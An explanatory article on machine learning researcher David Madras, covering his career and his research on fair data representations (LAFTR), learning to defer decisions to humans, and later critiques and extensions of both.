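# David Madras: Career and Research on Fair Machine Learning, Deferral and Robustness

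## Who is David Madras, and what has Madras said about automated decisions?

David Madras is a machine learning researcher who studies how computer models should take part in decisions about people. He completed a doctorate at the University of Toronto in 2023 and had joined Google by the end of that year. Machine learning programs learn patterns from past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Lenders can use them to estimate who will repay a loan, and courts to estimate who will offend again. Errors in these estimates can harm some groups more than others, and much of Madras's work is about that problem. Two papers from 2018 are central to this work. One presents LAFTR (Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations), a way to alter data so that predictions other people later make from it stay fair. The other describes a way to train models to pass some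 decisions to someone else.

### The Toronto years

The earliest paper listed for David Madras in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is a 2016 study of body-worn video with three co-authors. A first version of the deferral paper followed in 2017, and that year he also gave an overview of fairness in machine learning to an undergraduate AI group at Toronto. On his personal page at the University of Toronto, where the news items stop in 2020, he described himself as a doctoral student in the university's Machine Learning Group and at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. He said his main interest was better and fairer algorithmic decision-making, and he also listed causal inference (working out what causes what from data) and generative modelling (building models that can produce new data similar to existing data).

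Madras named one supervisor on that page, Richard Zemel. According to Columbia Engineering's *Richard Zemel*, Zemel taught computer science at Toronto from 2000, co-founded the Vector Institute and was its research director from 2018 to 2021. He has been a professor at Columbia since 2021.

Toniann Pitassi's role is a little less clear. She works on complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a computational problem demands, and on fairness and privacy in machine learning. She held a chair at Toronto before she too moved to Columbia University. Her list of students, the University of Toronto's *Current Graduate Students*, includes Madras with the note "joint with Richard Zemel", but Madras named only Zemel. The dblp entry for the thesis lists no supervisor, so Pitassi's formal position remains uncertain. She did regularly co-author papers with Madras.

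Elliot Creager, the remaining author of the LAFTR paper, was a fellow student whom Pitassi and Zemel also co-supervised. Creager finished a doctorate at Toronto in 2023, the same year as Madras, and is now an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering, according to the University of Waterloo's *Elliot Creager* page.

Madras often wrote with the same few people. Up to 2024, dblp lists twelve conference and workshop papers for Madras, counting the workshop and full versions of the deferral paper separately. Zemel co-wrote nine of them, Pitassi six and Creager five. All the papers with Pitassi date from 2018 to 2020. Everything in the bibliography except the thesis has at least one co-author, so it is rarely possible to tell who had which idea.

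Madras also attended a summer institute on AI and society that UCLA's law school co-hosted, and a conference on the economics of AI. He looked forward to meeting people "from far outside my research area" at the conference. He co-organised the first Pan-Canadian Self-Organizing Conference on Machine Learning, a meeting for graduate students, and was its programme chair.

### From internship to Google DeepMind

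Madras first worked at Google as an intern. He was at Google Brain, which was then one of the company's AI research groups, in Cambridge until mid-May 2019. Alex D'Amour supervised his work on causal inference and out-of-distribution detection, which means detecting when an input is unlike the data a model learned from. Madras, D'Amour and James Atwood presented a paper on closely related questions at a conference in 2020.

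He was in Kigali, Rwanda, until the end of that May, teaching a course on privacy and fairness with Creager, Pitassi and Zemel for students in the African Master's in Machine Intelligence. Madras's page gives no year for the course, but Creager's CV lists it as teaching assistant work in 2019.

Madras's thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in High-Stakes Decision-Making Systems*, came four years later, and dblp dates it to 2023. Two ideas in its title had already appeared in his slides from 2018, where he singled out "high-stakes" decisions as the ones where ethics matters and closed by suggesting that fairness can be seen as a problem of a whole system, of which the model is only a part.

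By December 2023 Madras was publishing from Google, the affiliation given for him in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the safety of language models that customers retrain on their own data. In June 2025, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) listed Madras and D'Amour at Google DeepMind, the laboratory Google formed in 2023 by merging Google Brain with DeepMind, and several of their co-authors at Google Research. In October, *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025), a paper on why short written instructions to a language model work well beyond the examples used to tune them, again listed Madras at Google DeepMind but Joshua Safyan only at "Google". The 2025 affiliations indicate where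 in the company each person worked. Because the 2023 affiliation is too broad to show this, the change is no evidence that Madras switched jobs.

Madras continued to work with Toronto collaborators after moving to industry. Another publication index, ML Anthology's *Madras, David*, lists three conference papers from 2025, including one co-written with Zemel.

### Views on automated decisions

Madras made his fullest public remarks for a general audience in spring 2018, when he spoke to the University of Toronto's news service about the deferral paper, which he was presenting that week at a conference in Vancouver. The university published the article as *Predict responsibly*, and the trade magazine R&D World reprinted it as *Predict Responsibly*, dated May 3, 2018.

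Madras said that many algorithms predict accurately but handle uncertainty poorly, and that when a badly calibrated one gets a decision wrong, it is usually very wrong. A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the predicted events happen. If such a model gives each of a thousand loan applicants a 90% chance of repaying, about 900 of them repay. A badly calibrated model might give an applicant a 99% chance when the true chance is close to 50%, and a loan officer reading that score would have no reason to look again.

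He also pointed out that a human user may understand a situation better than the computer does, either because the relevant information is too qualitative to record or because something has happened that nobody entered into the system. One could imagine a loan officer who knows that an applicant's missed payments all fell during a stay in hospital. This problem is probably harder to fix than poor calibration, because engineers can correct a model's confidence using the data they have, but that correction can't supply a fact missing from the data. Madras and his co-authors wanted the algorithm to be able to answer "I don't know" and leave the decision to a person.

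How much this matters depends on the stakes. Madras's example of a harmless error was Facebook tagging the wrong person in a photograph. His high-stakes example was medicine, where a model might report how unsure it is and a doctor should then decide on treatment. Both uses were hypothetical, and he said the researchers had not yet applied the model to any specific task.

Zemel said in the same article that records of past loan approvals or prison sentences contain the biases of the people who made those decisions, and that a model trained on them will learn those biases. A model that learns when to defer also needs such records, to learn how the human decision-maker behaves. So the person who receives the difficult cases may be the one whose bias is in the data. Answering "I don't know" helps only to the extent that whoever takes over does better than the model, and it isn't clear from Madras's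 remarks to the news service when that is the case.

In his last example, about correlation, Madras described a loan algorithm that might learn that people in a certain postal code repay less often. Living there does not cause anyone to default, he said, and treating it as if it did can be a source of unfairness. In a talk the same year, he used postal codes to make a separate point. A lender might delete race from its data in the hope of treating everyone alike, but if people of different races tend to live in different places, the postal code still carries much of the deleted information, and a model can still use it. In a town where address revealed nothing about race, this second problem would disappear, but a reliable applicant would still be penalized for the neighbours' defaults.

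In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a 2018 talk in a summer series at Princess Margaret Hospital, Madras told the audience that fairness usually trades off against accuracy. A lender, for instance, might object that it would lose money by ignoring a real correlation. Where people find the trade-off unacceptable, he suggested gathering more data on the disadvantaged group, recording more attributes of each person, or modelling the groups separately.

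The hospital slides also cover cases in which nobody intended to discriminate. Madras used Google Translate to translate "She is a doctor" into Turkish, whose pronoun "o" has no gender, and back into English, which produced "He is a doctor". The same process changed a nurse from "he" to "she". Madras explained that the system relied only on probabilities, and that "he" precedes "is a doctor" more often in the text it learned from. Madras also cited Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that online advertisements hinting at a criminal record appeared more often beside names common among black children than beside names common among white children. Madras asked the audience who was responsible for this and how to regulate it, but didn't answer either question. The slides don't discuss regulation further or mention catastrophic AI risk.

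Madras does not oppose automated decisions in any of these remarks. In his slides, he notes that a defendant who stays in jail instead of getting bail may lose a job and is more likely to plead guilty, and that the defendant's family suffers. He also notes that prediction tools can be more accurate than judges. He told the university's news service that attention to fairness, privacy and safety would make machine learning more applicable to high-stakes uses.

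### Two measures of fairness

Madras then turned from the bail example to a well-known dispute over a tool called COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica studied the tool's predictions for more than 7,000 defendants in Florida. In Madras's summary, black defendants were more often wrongly denied bail, and white defendants were more often wrongly granted it. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its tool satisfied a different definition of fairness, which turned out to be incompatible with ProPublica's.

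Definitions of this type start from a sensitive attribute, a trait such as race, sex or age on which predictions should not unfairly depend. Demographic parity requires that two groups receive the positive prediction at the same rate, which for loans means equal approval rates. Equalized odds requires that false positive rates and false negative rates be equal across groups. In lending, a false positive is a loan to someone who will default, and a false negative is a refusal of someone who would have repaid. Demographic parity therefore makes the prediction statistically independent of the sensitive attribute, and equalized odds makes it independent of that attribute given the true outcome.

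An invented example shows how the two differ. A bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups. Sixty applicants in group A and 40 in group B would repay their loans, and the rest would default. The bank considers two lending rules.

| Rule | Group | Approved among those who would repay | Approved among those who would default | Approval rate | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
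| Rule 1 | A | 45 of 60 | 5 of 40 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Rule 1 | B | 35 of 40 | 15 of 60 | 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Rule 2 | A | 45 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 55% | 25% | 25% |
| Rule 2 | B | 30 of 40 | 15 of 60 | 45% | 25% | 25% |

Rule 1 satisfies demographic parity, since half of each group gets a loan. But it is twice as likely to refuse a reliable applicant from group A as one from group B, so it fails equalized odds. Rule 2 satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity.

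No cleverer rule would get the bank out of this. Write *r* for the share of a group that would repay, FNR for the false negative rate and FPR for the false positive rate. The group's approval rate is then

*r* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *r*) × FPR.

If both groups have the same error rates, their approval rates differ by (1 − FNR − FPR) times the difference in *r*. Under Rule 2, the approval gap is 0.5 × 0.2, or ten percentage points, as in the table. The approval rates are equal only if the groups repay at the same rate or the two error rates add to one. In the second case, the bank's predictions are worthless because it approves reliable and unreliable applicants equally often. Even a perfect predictor would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

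The table also contains a version of the COMPAS dispute. Under Rule 2, 45 of the 55 approved borrowers in group A repay (about 82%), compared with 30 of the 45 in group B (about 67%). People who judge the rule by its error rates will call it even-handed, but others will object that approval is a weaker sign of repayment in group B.

Madras's slide headed "The One True Fairness Definition" reads "Probably doesn't exist", and he concluded that many definitions are useful and none is perfect. In the 2025 fairness paper he co-authored, Pfohl and colleagues argue that when data faithfully reflect a society with real disparities, even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups, so equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness. They recommend that evaluators state their assumptions about what causes the groups to differ before interpreting a gap in performance.

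## How can data be prepared so that other people's predictions are fair?

Often one company holds data about people and another makes predictions from it. In online advertising, a data owner may sell records to a prediction vendor, which then sells advertisers predictions about who will buy what. The vendor profits from accuracy, and the owner can't inspect every model the vendor trains. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), Madras, Creager and colleagues asked what the owner could do to the data before selling it. They wanted to protect against both indifferent vendors, who care only about accuracy, and adversarial vendors, who discriminate on purpose.

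Since a postal code can reveal a deleted attribute, the owner can instead replace each record with a representation, a list of numbers that keeps most of what is useful for prediction but makes the sensitive attribute hard to guess. Zemel and others introduced fair representations in 2013, and in 2016 Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey proposed the general design that LAFTR uses. Madras and his co-authors added a different objective for the adversary, proofs linking it to several measures of fairness, and a detailed test on tasks the owner had not planned for.

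### How LAFTR works

LAFTR trains four neural networks together. In the simplest case the sensitive attribute *A* is either 0 or 1, so there are two groups.

- The encoder turns a record *X* into a representation *Z*. It may also see *A*.
- The classifier predicts a label *Y*, such as high or low income, from *Z*.
- The decoder rebuilds *X* from *Z* and *A*.
- The adversary guesses *A* from *Z*.

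The classifier stands in for an indifferent vendor, and the adversary for one who discriminates. The decoder matters when the owner doesn't know what buyers will want to predict. Without it, training would tend to remove everything irrelevant to the one label *Y*, leaving a representation of little use for predicting anything else.

A single objective combines the three aims:

*L* = α × (classification error) + β × (reconstruction error) + γ × (adversary's score).

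Training adjusts the weights of the encoder, classifier and decoder to make *L* smaller, and those of the adversary to make *L* larger. The owner chooses α, β and γ. A larger γ puts more emphasis on hiding the attribute but usually lowers accuracy. Setting α or β to zero removes its term from *L*.

With the adversary held fixed, training adjusts the other three networks slightly to lower *L*. It then holds those three fixed and adjusts the adversary to raise *L*, and the two steps repeat. If the adversary starts using a new clue to the attribute, the encoder's next updates tend to remove that clue. After training, the owner keeps only the encoder and sells its output.

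For demographic parity, the adversary's score is the share of group 0 it identifies correctly, plus the same share for group 1, minus one. Averaging within each group matters when the groups differ in size. If 90% of the people in a dataset belong to group 0, an adversary that always answers "group 0" is right 90% of the time without having learned anything, but its score under LAFTR is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Edwards and Storkey had used cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. Madras and his co-authors constructed an unbalanced example in which training the adversary with cross-entropy goes wrong but training it with the group averages doesn't. For equalized odds, the adversary also sees the true label, and its score is the sum of its accuracies in the four combinations of group and label, minus two.

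The adversary receives *Z*, the same data a future vendor would work with, because the owner has to worry about classifiers that nobody has trained yet. In a method that other researchers published at about the same time, the adversary receives only the classifier's predictions, so it tests only that classifier. Madras and colleagues show that even a perfect adversary of this kind only adds the classifier's own fairness gap to the objective as a penalty.

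### What the theorem guarantees

A classifier's demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. The theorem is that no classifier working from *Z* can have a gap larger than the best possible adversary's score.

The proof turns a classifier into an adversary. Suppose a classifier gives the positive prediction to a share *p*₀ of group 0 and a smaller share *p*₁ of group 1. Let an adversary guess "group 0" whenever the classifier's prediction is positive and "group 1" whenever it is negative. This adversary is right about *p*₀ of group 0 and 1 − *p*₁ of group 1, so its score is

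*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₁) − 1 = *p*₀ − *p*₁,

which is exactly the classifier's gap. The best adversary scores at least as much. If the classifier favours group 1, the same argument works with the guesses swapped. The proof for equalized odds repeats the construction separately for people with each true label.

In an invented example, an adversary correctly classifies 70% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, so its score is 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3. If no adversary can do better, no lender using these representations can have approval rates more than 30 percentage points apart, whatever model it trains. But if someone then builds a larger network that correctly classifies 85% of group 0 and 75% of group 1, the score rises to 0.6 and the limit of 0.3 no longer holds. A lender could approve everyone the network classifies as group 0, which would mean approving 85% of group 0 and 25% of group 1, a gap of 60 points.

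The theorem is correct, but it is about the best adversary among all possible functions. Training produces one adversary of a size the owner picked, and it may not be the best of that size. Madras and his co-authors warned that an owner with a weak adversary will underestimate how unfair a vendor can be. Most of the later criticism is about how often owners do this.

### The income and health tests

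The first test used the Adult dataset, more than 40,000 records from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Gender was the sensitive attribute. The researchers trained an encoder, froze it, and then trained a new classifier on its output with no fairness requirement, as an indifferent vendor would. They did this seven times for each of a range of values of γ. When they required a small gap on a given measure of fairness, the version of LAFTR trained for that measure was the most accurate. It also did better than the cross-entropy objective at these small gaps. At larger gaps the results were uneven, which they attributed to the instability of adversarial training.

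The second test is closer to the situation of an owner and a vendor. It used the Heritage Health dataset, which has insurance claims and medical records for more than 60,000 patients. The sensitive attribute was whether a patient was over or under 70. The researchers trained the encoder with labels from the Charlson Index, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in the next several years. They then used the representations for ten new tasks, each predicting whether a patient had filed a claim for a particular group of conditions that year.

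LAFTR had the smallest equalized-odds gap on seven of the ten tasks. This gap is the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates. Madras and colleagues reported an average improvement of about 20% over a classifier trained on the raw data, with a loss of accuracy only slightly larger than that of the other methods. Their task-by-task figures suggest an improvement of about 40%, since the gap averages 0.26 for the raw-data classifier and 0.16 for LAFTR. It isn't clear where the 20% figure comes from. The improvement also varied a lot, with the gap falling from 0.181 to 0.051 on one group of conditions but only from 0.510 to 0.439 on another.

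Comparisons with other methods support showing the adversary the representation. One alternative added a fairness penalty while learning to predict the Charlson Index, and another used an adversary that saw only the predictions and the true label. On the new tasks their gaps averaged 0.23 and 0.25, about the same as the 0.24 for a representation learned without regard to fairness. A model trained to be fair on one task can still produce a representation that lets a vendor make unfair predictions on another.

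The researchers also trained a new adversary on the finished representations. It guessed the age group with an accuracy of 0.761, while always naming the larger group would have given about 0.74. For the other methods, the accuracy was between 0.784 and 0.787. The result of 0.761 doesn't establish that the age group was almost completely hidden, because unbalanced groups distort plain accuracy. An adversary that correctly identified 80% of the larger group and 65% of the smaller one would also have an accuracy of 0.761, but its score in the theorem would be 0.45.

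### Stronger adversaries and provable limits

The survey *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warned that users with more powerful models than the owner's might recover the protected attribute. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) tested this on the Adult data. They trained LAFTR against a small adversary, with one hidden layer of eight neurons, and then attacked the result with a network of three layers of 200 neurons. They ran similar tests on two other adversarial methods, MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting, after simple preprocessing of the representations.

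| Method | Accuracy on income | Attribute recovered by the type of adversary used in training | Attribute recovered by a stronger attack | Provable limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFTR | 86.09% | 72.05% | 84.58% | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.90% | 50.00% | 85.18% | none |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 85.99% | 66.68% | 74.50% | none |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.43% | not applicable | 59.56% | 61.12% |

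If these recovery rates are averages over the two groups, as the formula behind the provable limit implies, an owner relying on the small adversary would have promised a parity gap of at most 0.44 when the true limit was at least 0.69. An eight-neuron adversary is easy to fool, and training against a larger one might have forced LAFTR to hide more, but it would not necessarily have solved the problem. MaxEnt-ARL trained against a bigger adversary, which ended up doing no better than chance, and the attack still recovered the attribute 85% of the time.

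Fair Normalizing Flows gets its limit by using a separate encoder for each group, each of which can be run backwards. This makes it possible to calculate how likely each representation is in each group. The best adversary picks the likelier group, so the limit doesn't depend on how well anyone trains an adversary. In this test, the method reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. The calculation needs an estimate of how the original data are distributed, and the guarantee strictly applies only to that estimate, but in Balunović and colleagues' experiments the limits also held on the real data.

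The need for such an estimate was one reason an overlapping group of researchers developed a second approach. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses a decision tree to sort people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. The data's owner can then count how many people from each group fall into each cell, allow for sampling error, and calculate, with 95% confidence, a limit on what the best adversary can achieve. For one representation of the health data, an ordinary classifier had a parity gap of 26.2 percentage points, and the certified limit was 39.1. The researchers trained 24 more classifiers on that representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below the limit.

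FARE loses some detail because it makes people in the same cell indistinguishable. On the main tasks, its best accuracy was up to 1.5% below that of a model trained on the raw data. The certificates were much looser on new health tasks, which were similar to those Madras and his co-authors used. There, representations with measured gaps of at most 20 points had certified limits of 48 to 73 points. An owner could honestly offer such a certificate, but it might not reassure a buyer much.

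Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, made the more basic objection that a representation keeps all the information about the sensitive attribute if the network involves no randomness and every layer maps different inputs to different outputs. Training can then only make that information harder to extract. Their theorem assumes unlimited numerical precision and doesn't cover networks that use ReLU, a common function that turns all negative values into zero and so can merge different inputs. They also ran an experiment with eight methods and six datasets that included automated searches for the best attacking model, and concluded that methods without randomness or coarse rounding have serious trouble removing sensitive information. Still, they see one advantage unique to fair representations, that a trusted party can prepare the data for a user who never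 sees the attribute. LAFTR was designed for essentially this setting.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) assessed LAFTR more directly in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. They chose several maximum parity gaps and trained each method 20 times on different samples of the data. LAFTR could stay within the maximum on the validation data used to tune it, but often exceeded it on test data, even for the same task. It exceeded the maximum even more often when the task was to predict the sensitive attribute itself. Even when the vendor is indifferent, then, an owner who checks a representation carefully may still be wrong about how fair the resulting predictions will be for new people.

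Luo and colleagues' own method, FRG, trains an adversary separately from the encoder, tests it on held-out data, and withholds any representation that fails. It stayed within the chosen maximum in at least 90% of runs. But its formal guarantee assumes an optimal adversary, which they approximate by training one. FRG therefore handles sampling error much better than LAFTR does, but it still relies on the assumption that caused LAFTR's trouble.

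*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar result for a different adversarial model. The adversary's guesses became less accurate during training, but a classifier trained afterwards could still recover the attributes. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses LAFTR as a test case on law school data, with one version meant to hide race and another meant to hide gender. It notes that how these models are judged can depend on the performance metric used.

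LAFTR seems better than selling raw data for an owner worried about vendors who are indifferent to fairness, though it is less dependable than the 2018 results suggest. It offers little assurance against a vendor who sets out to discriminate, unless the owner can find a separate way to limit what the best adversary can do.

### Several attributes, past decisions and long-term effects

LAFTR also requires the owner to choose the sensitive attribute before training, but a buyer may later need fairness for a different group, or for a combination such as Black women over 60. In *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (2019), Creager, Madras and colleagues trained an encoder that stores information about each attribute in a separate part of the representation and keeps the parts independent. A user can then delete the parts for whichever attributes matter. On artificial images,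 this removed almost all the parity gap with little loss of accuracy, while rival methods reduced the gap by no more than about 0.05. Results on neighbourhood crime statistics and celebrity photographs were more mixed, and no method did well for every subgroup.

*Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) addresses data distorted by past decisions. Drug arrest records, for instance, partly reflect where the police were sent and don't show what would have happened had they gone elsewhere. The researchers built a causal model that lets the sensitive attribute affect both the decision and the outcome, and infers other hidden influences from the recorded data. They tested it on data from a programme for premature infants, with simulated outcomes and the mother's race as the sensitive attribute. The model's decisions fell short of the best possible average outcome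 by 0.19, compared with 0.21 for a causal model that treated race as an ordinary feature and 0.31 to 0.37 for non-causal models. The racial gap in how often it chose the right treatment was also slightly smaller. The method needs recorded data that reflect every important hidden influence, which is hard to check in practice.

Decisions can also change the people they are about. A borrower who defaults gets a lower credit score, which affects the next application, so a rule that looks fair today may widen a gap over time. Researchers had studied such effects in lending, hiring and policing, but their models were hard to compare. In *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) showed that many of these models can be written in a common form as causal graphs, which are diagrams of which variables affect which. An analyst can replace the decision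 rule in the graph to see what another rule would do. The graph serves as a simulator if the workings of the system are known. In experiments where they were not, causal assumptions improved estimates of a new rule's effects from data collected under an old one.

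## When should a model leave the decision to someone else?

In *Predict Responsibly*, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed training a model to hand over a case only when the next decision-maker is likely to do better with it. One of their examples is a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, so it hands any case that might be one to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, it would be better for the model to answer despite its uncertainty.

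Since the 1950s, researchers had studied models that can decline to answer. In rejection learning, the model receives a fixed penalty for each refusal, regardless of what happens to the case afterwards. Madras and his co-authors objected that someone often still has to decide the case, as when a judge must grant or deny bail. They called their alternative "learning to defer".

### From a fixed cost to the next person's mistakes

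Let *s* be 1 if the model passes a case on and 0 if it predicts. For each case, rejection learning adds this amount to the total that training tries to make small:

(1 − *s*) × (model's loss) + *s* × γ.

The loss measures how bad a prediction is, and γ is the refusal cost. Learning to defer replaces the fixed cost with the loss of whoever decides next:

(1 − *s*) × (model's loss) + *s* × (decision-maker's loss + δ).

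Here δ is an optional extra penalty for passing, for example to account for a doctor's time. Suppose the decision-maker's loss is α on every case. The loss from passing is then always α + δ, and choosing δ = γ − α makes the two formulas identical. Rejection learning is therefore the special case that assumes the next decision-maker does equally well on every case.

An invented example shows how the assumption can lead to more errors. On case A, the model errs 30% of the time and the doctor 40%. On case B, the model errs 20% of the time and the doctor 5%. The penalty for refusing is 0.25, and δ is zero.

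| Rule | Who decides A | Who decides B | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | model (0.30) | model (0.20) | 0.50 |
| Doctor alone | doctor (0.40) | doctor (0.05) | 0.45 |
| Rejection learning | doctor (0.40) | model (0.20) | 0.60 |
| Learning to defer | model (0.30) | doctor (0.05) | 0.35 |

Rejection learning passes A to the doctor because 0.30 is more than the refusal penalty of 0.25, and keeps B because 0.20 is less. The result is worse than leaving both cases to the model or both to the doctor. No fixed penalty leads to the best division of work, because the model passes both cases if the penalty is below 0.20, only A if it is between 0.20 and 0.30, and neither if it is above 0.30.

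### Two ways to train the model, and a fairness penalty

The simpler of the two training methods starts with an ordinary model that gives each case a score between 0 and 1. The researchers then choose two thresholds, and the model predicts "no" below the lower one, predicts "yes" above the upper one, and leaves the cases in between to someone else. To make the system fairer, they let each group have its own pair of thresholds and choose the values by trying 1,000 random combinations.

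Thresholds can take account of how good the decision-maker is overall, but they depend only on the model's score. If the model gives case A a score of 0.7 and case B a score of 0.8, any deferral band around 0.5 that is wide enough to include B also includes A. The second method avoids this by training a gate, a network that takes both the case itself and the model's prediction as input and outputs a probability of deferring. During training, the system chooses randomly whether to defer or predict according to that probability, using a smooth approximation so that the gate can learn from the result. In use, it defers whenever the probability is above one half.

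Both methods can include a fairness penalty, which is the equalized-odds gap averaged over the two kinds of error and multiplied by a weight the developer chooses. Madras and his co-authors called this gap "disparate impact", a term that more often refers to unequal rates of favourable decisions. The penalty applies to the final decisions of the whole system, including those the person makes, so the model can reduce it by deferring less often on a group the person treats badly.

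### What the experiments found

Madras and his co-authors tested the idea on the COMPAS data, predicting whether defendants would reoffend, with race as the sensitive attribute. They also tested it on the Heritage Health data, predicting whether a patient's Charlson Index was above zero, with age as the sensitive attribute. Neither dataset records suitable human decisions, so they trained a second model to stand in for the human decision-maker and gave it information that the first model lacked.

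The simulated decision-maker had an error rate of 24% on COMPAS, against 29% for the model, and 16% on Health, against 21%. The extra information on Health was the patient's main group of conditions, which a doctor might well know. On COMPAS it was whether the defendant later reoffended violently, which no judge could know when setting bail and which reveals the correct answer for those who did. This is a convenient way to simulate someone who knows more about some cases, but the 24% error rate does not show how accurate judges are.

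The researchers compared deferral with rejection learning for three kinds of decision-maker, and reported the gains as curves across many settings.

- **Accurate, but not trained to be fair.** Deferral gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Most of the benefit was in fairness, since the decision-maker was already accurate, and it was largest for models that deferred often.
- **Highly biased.** The researchers trained this decision-maker with a reward for treating the groups unequally. Deferral kept its advantage. On COMPAS, the deferring models passed on fewer cases than they did with the ordinary decision-maker, and deferred at different rates for the two racial groups. Rejection models behaved the same way with both decision-makers, since nothing in their training distinguishes one from the other.
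- **Inconsistent.** The researchers took the decision-maker's predictions for one subgroup, younger defendants on COMPAS and men on Health, and flipped each with a probability of 30%. This made the decision-maker less accurate overall than the model. Even so, the best deferring models were more accurate than either one alone, because they sent over more cases from the subgroup where the decision-maker was still reliable.

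The inconsistent case is the most persuasive of the three, because someone comparing overall error rates would have dropped the decision-maker altogether. The researchers also split each dataset into four subgroups and found that the most accurate deferring models had the highest accuracy on their weakest subgroup too.

All of this evidence comes from simulated decision-makers whose mistakes follow a pattern the researchers built in, and a gate may detect such a pattern more easily than a real doctor's weaknesses. The method also assumes that the decision-maker doesn't tire, learn, or react to the kinds of cases the model sends. Later researchers have worked on both limitations, but the first major criticism was about the mathematics.

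### Does the training loss lead to the best rule?

A hospital cares about the number of wrong decisions, but training can't easily minimise that number directly, because a small change to a network usually changes no decisions. Developers instead minimise a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising it also minimises the number of wrong decisions.

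Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, first wrote down the best possible rule. The system should defer when the expert's chance of being right about a case is at least as high as the probability of the likeliest label. They then proposed a surrogate that treats "defer" as one more label. The network gives every label, including "defer", a share of a total of 1, and the loss on each case is

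−log(share of the true label) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer").

At the minimum, each ordinary label's share is its true probability divided by 1 + *q*, where *q* is the expert's chance of being right, and the share of "defer" is *q*/(1 + *q*). The action with the largest share is therefore the best one. Suppose the model's error rates in the example above are the lowest achievable from its data. On case A, the likelier label gets 0.7/1.6, or 0.44, and "defer" gets 0.6/1.6, or 0.38, so the model predicts. On case B, the shares are 0.41 and 0.49, so it defers.

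They proved that a version of the 2018 loss, which they had extended to more than two labels, isn't consistent. It uses log loss for the model, which depends on how confident the model was, but counts each of the expert's mistakes as a loss of 1. On case A, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected log loss of 0.61 and the doctor has an expected loss of 0.40, so the loss favours the doctor even though the doctor is less accurate.

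The original loss used log loss for both the model and the expert, which removes this mismatch but can still penalize an overconfident expert too heavily. A doctor who is right 95% of the time but always claims to be 99.9% sure has an expected log loss of about 0.35, compared with 0.33 for a calibrated model that is right 90% of the time. The system would therefore keep a case that it should pass to the doctor. This loss also requires the doctor's level of confidence, and many records contain only the decision.

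Mozannar and Sontag found one advantage of the 2018 approach. If some classifier and gate of the chosen kind could together make no mistakes, minimising its loss would find such a pair. In practice, their version of it sometimes did badly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it learned never to defer to a simulated expert who was perfect on some categories and guessed on the rest. The network had fitted its training images so well that its own loss fell towards zero, while the expert's did not change. This looks to me like overfitting as much as inconsistency, since the same loss leads to too much deferral on case A. On simpler artificial data, the new method's advantage over the 2018 approach was only 2.01 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 4.06.

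They also disagreed about what the classifier should learn. Madras and his co-authors had noted that it can help to stop the gate's training from altering the classifier, so that the classifier stays good on its own. Mozannar and Sontag wanted the classifier to specialise. They argued that if a simple classifier can't fit everyone and the expert handles one group perfectly, it should concentrate on the other group. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, replied that such a classifier is weakest on the cases it would defer, which is dangerous if the experts are absent. For a hospital or bank whose staffing varies, that seems a good reason to accept a slightly less specialised classifier.

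Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 experiments support the original decision to penalise the whole system for unfairness. They measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as hateful or offensive than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for a classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert. When a standard method divided the tweets between them by confidence, the gap rose to 0.449, which separate checks of the classifier and the expert would not have revealed. Mozannar and Sontag's own loss, which had no fairness penalty, did not do significantly better.

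### Several experts

In most organisations, a model could pass a case to more than one person. Alves and colleagues, who mostly work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, pointed out that always choosing the best expert would send every case to one overworked analyst. Their system learns each analyst's likely errors from past cases, each reviewed by only one analyst, then assigns new cases within everyone's daily limits. It can also give a missed fraud more weight than a false alarm. With teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced weighted errors by an average of 8.4%.

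Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding experts often makes a system perform worse, even though it could in principle ignore the new ones. They trained a system on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with simulated specialists in different dog breeds. With a standard extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the error rate rose from 42.7% with four specialists to 48.0% with twenty.

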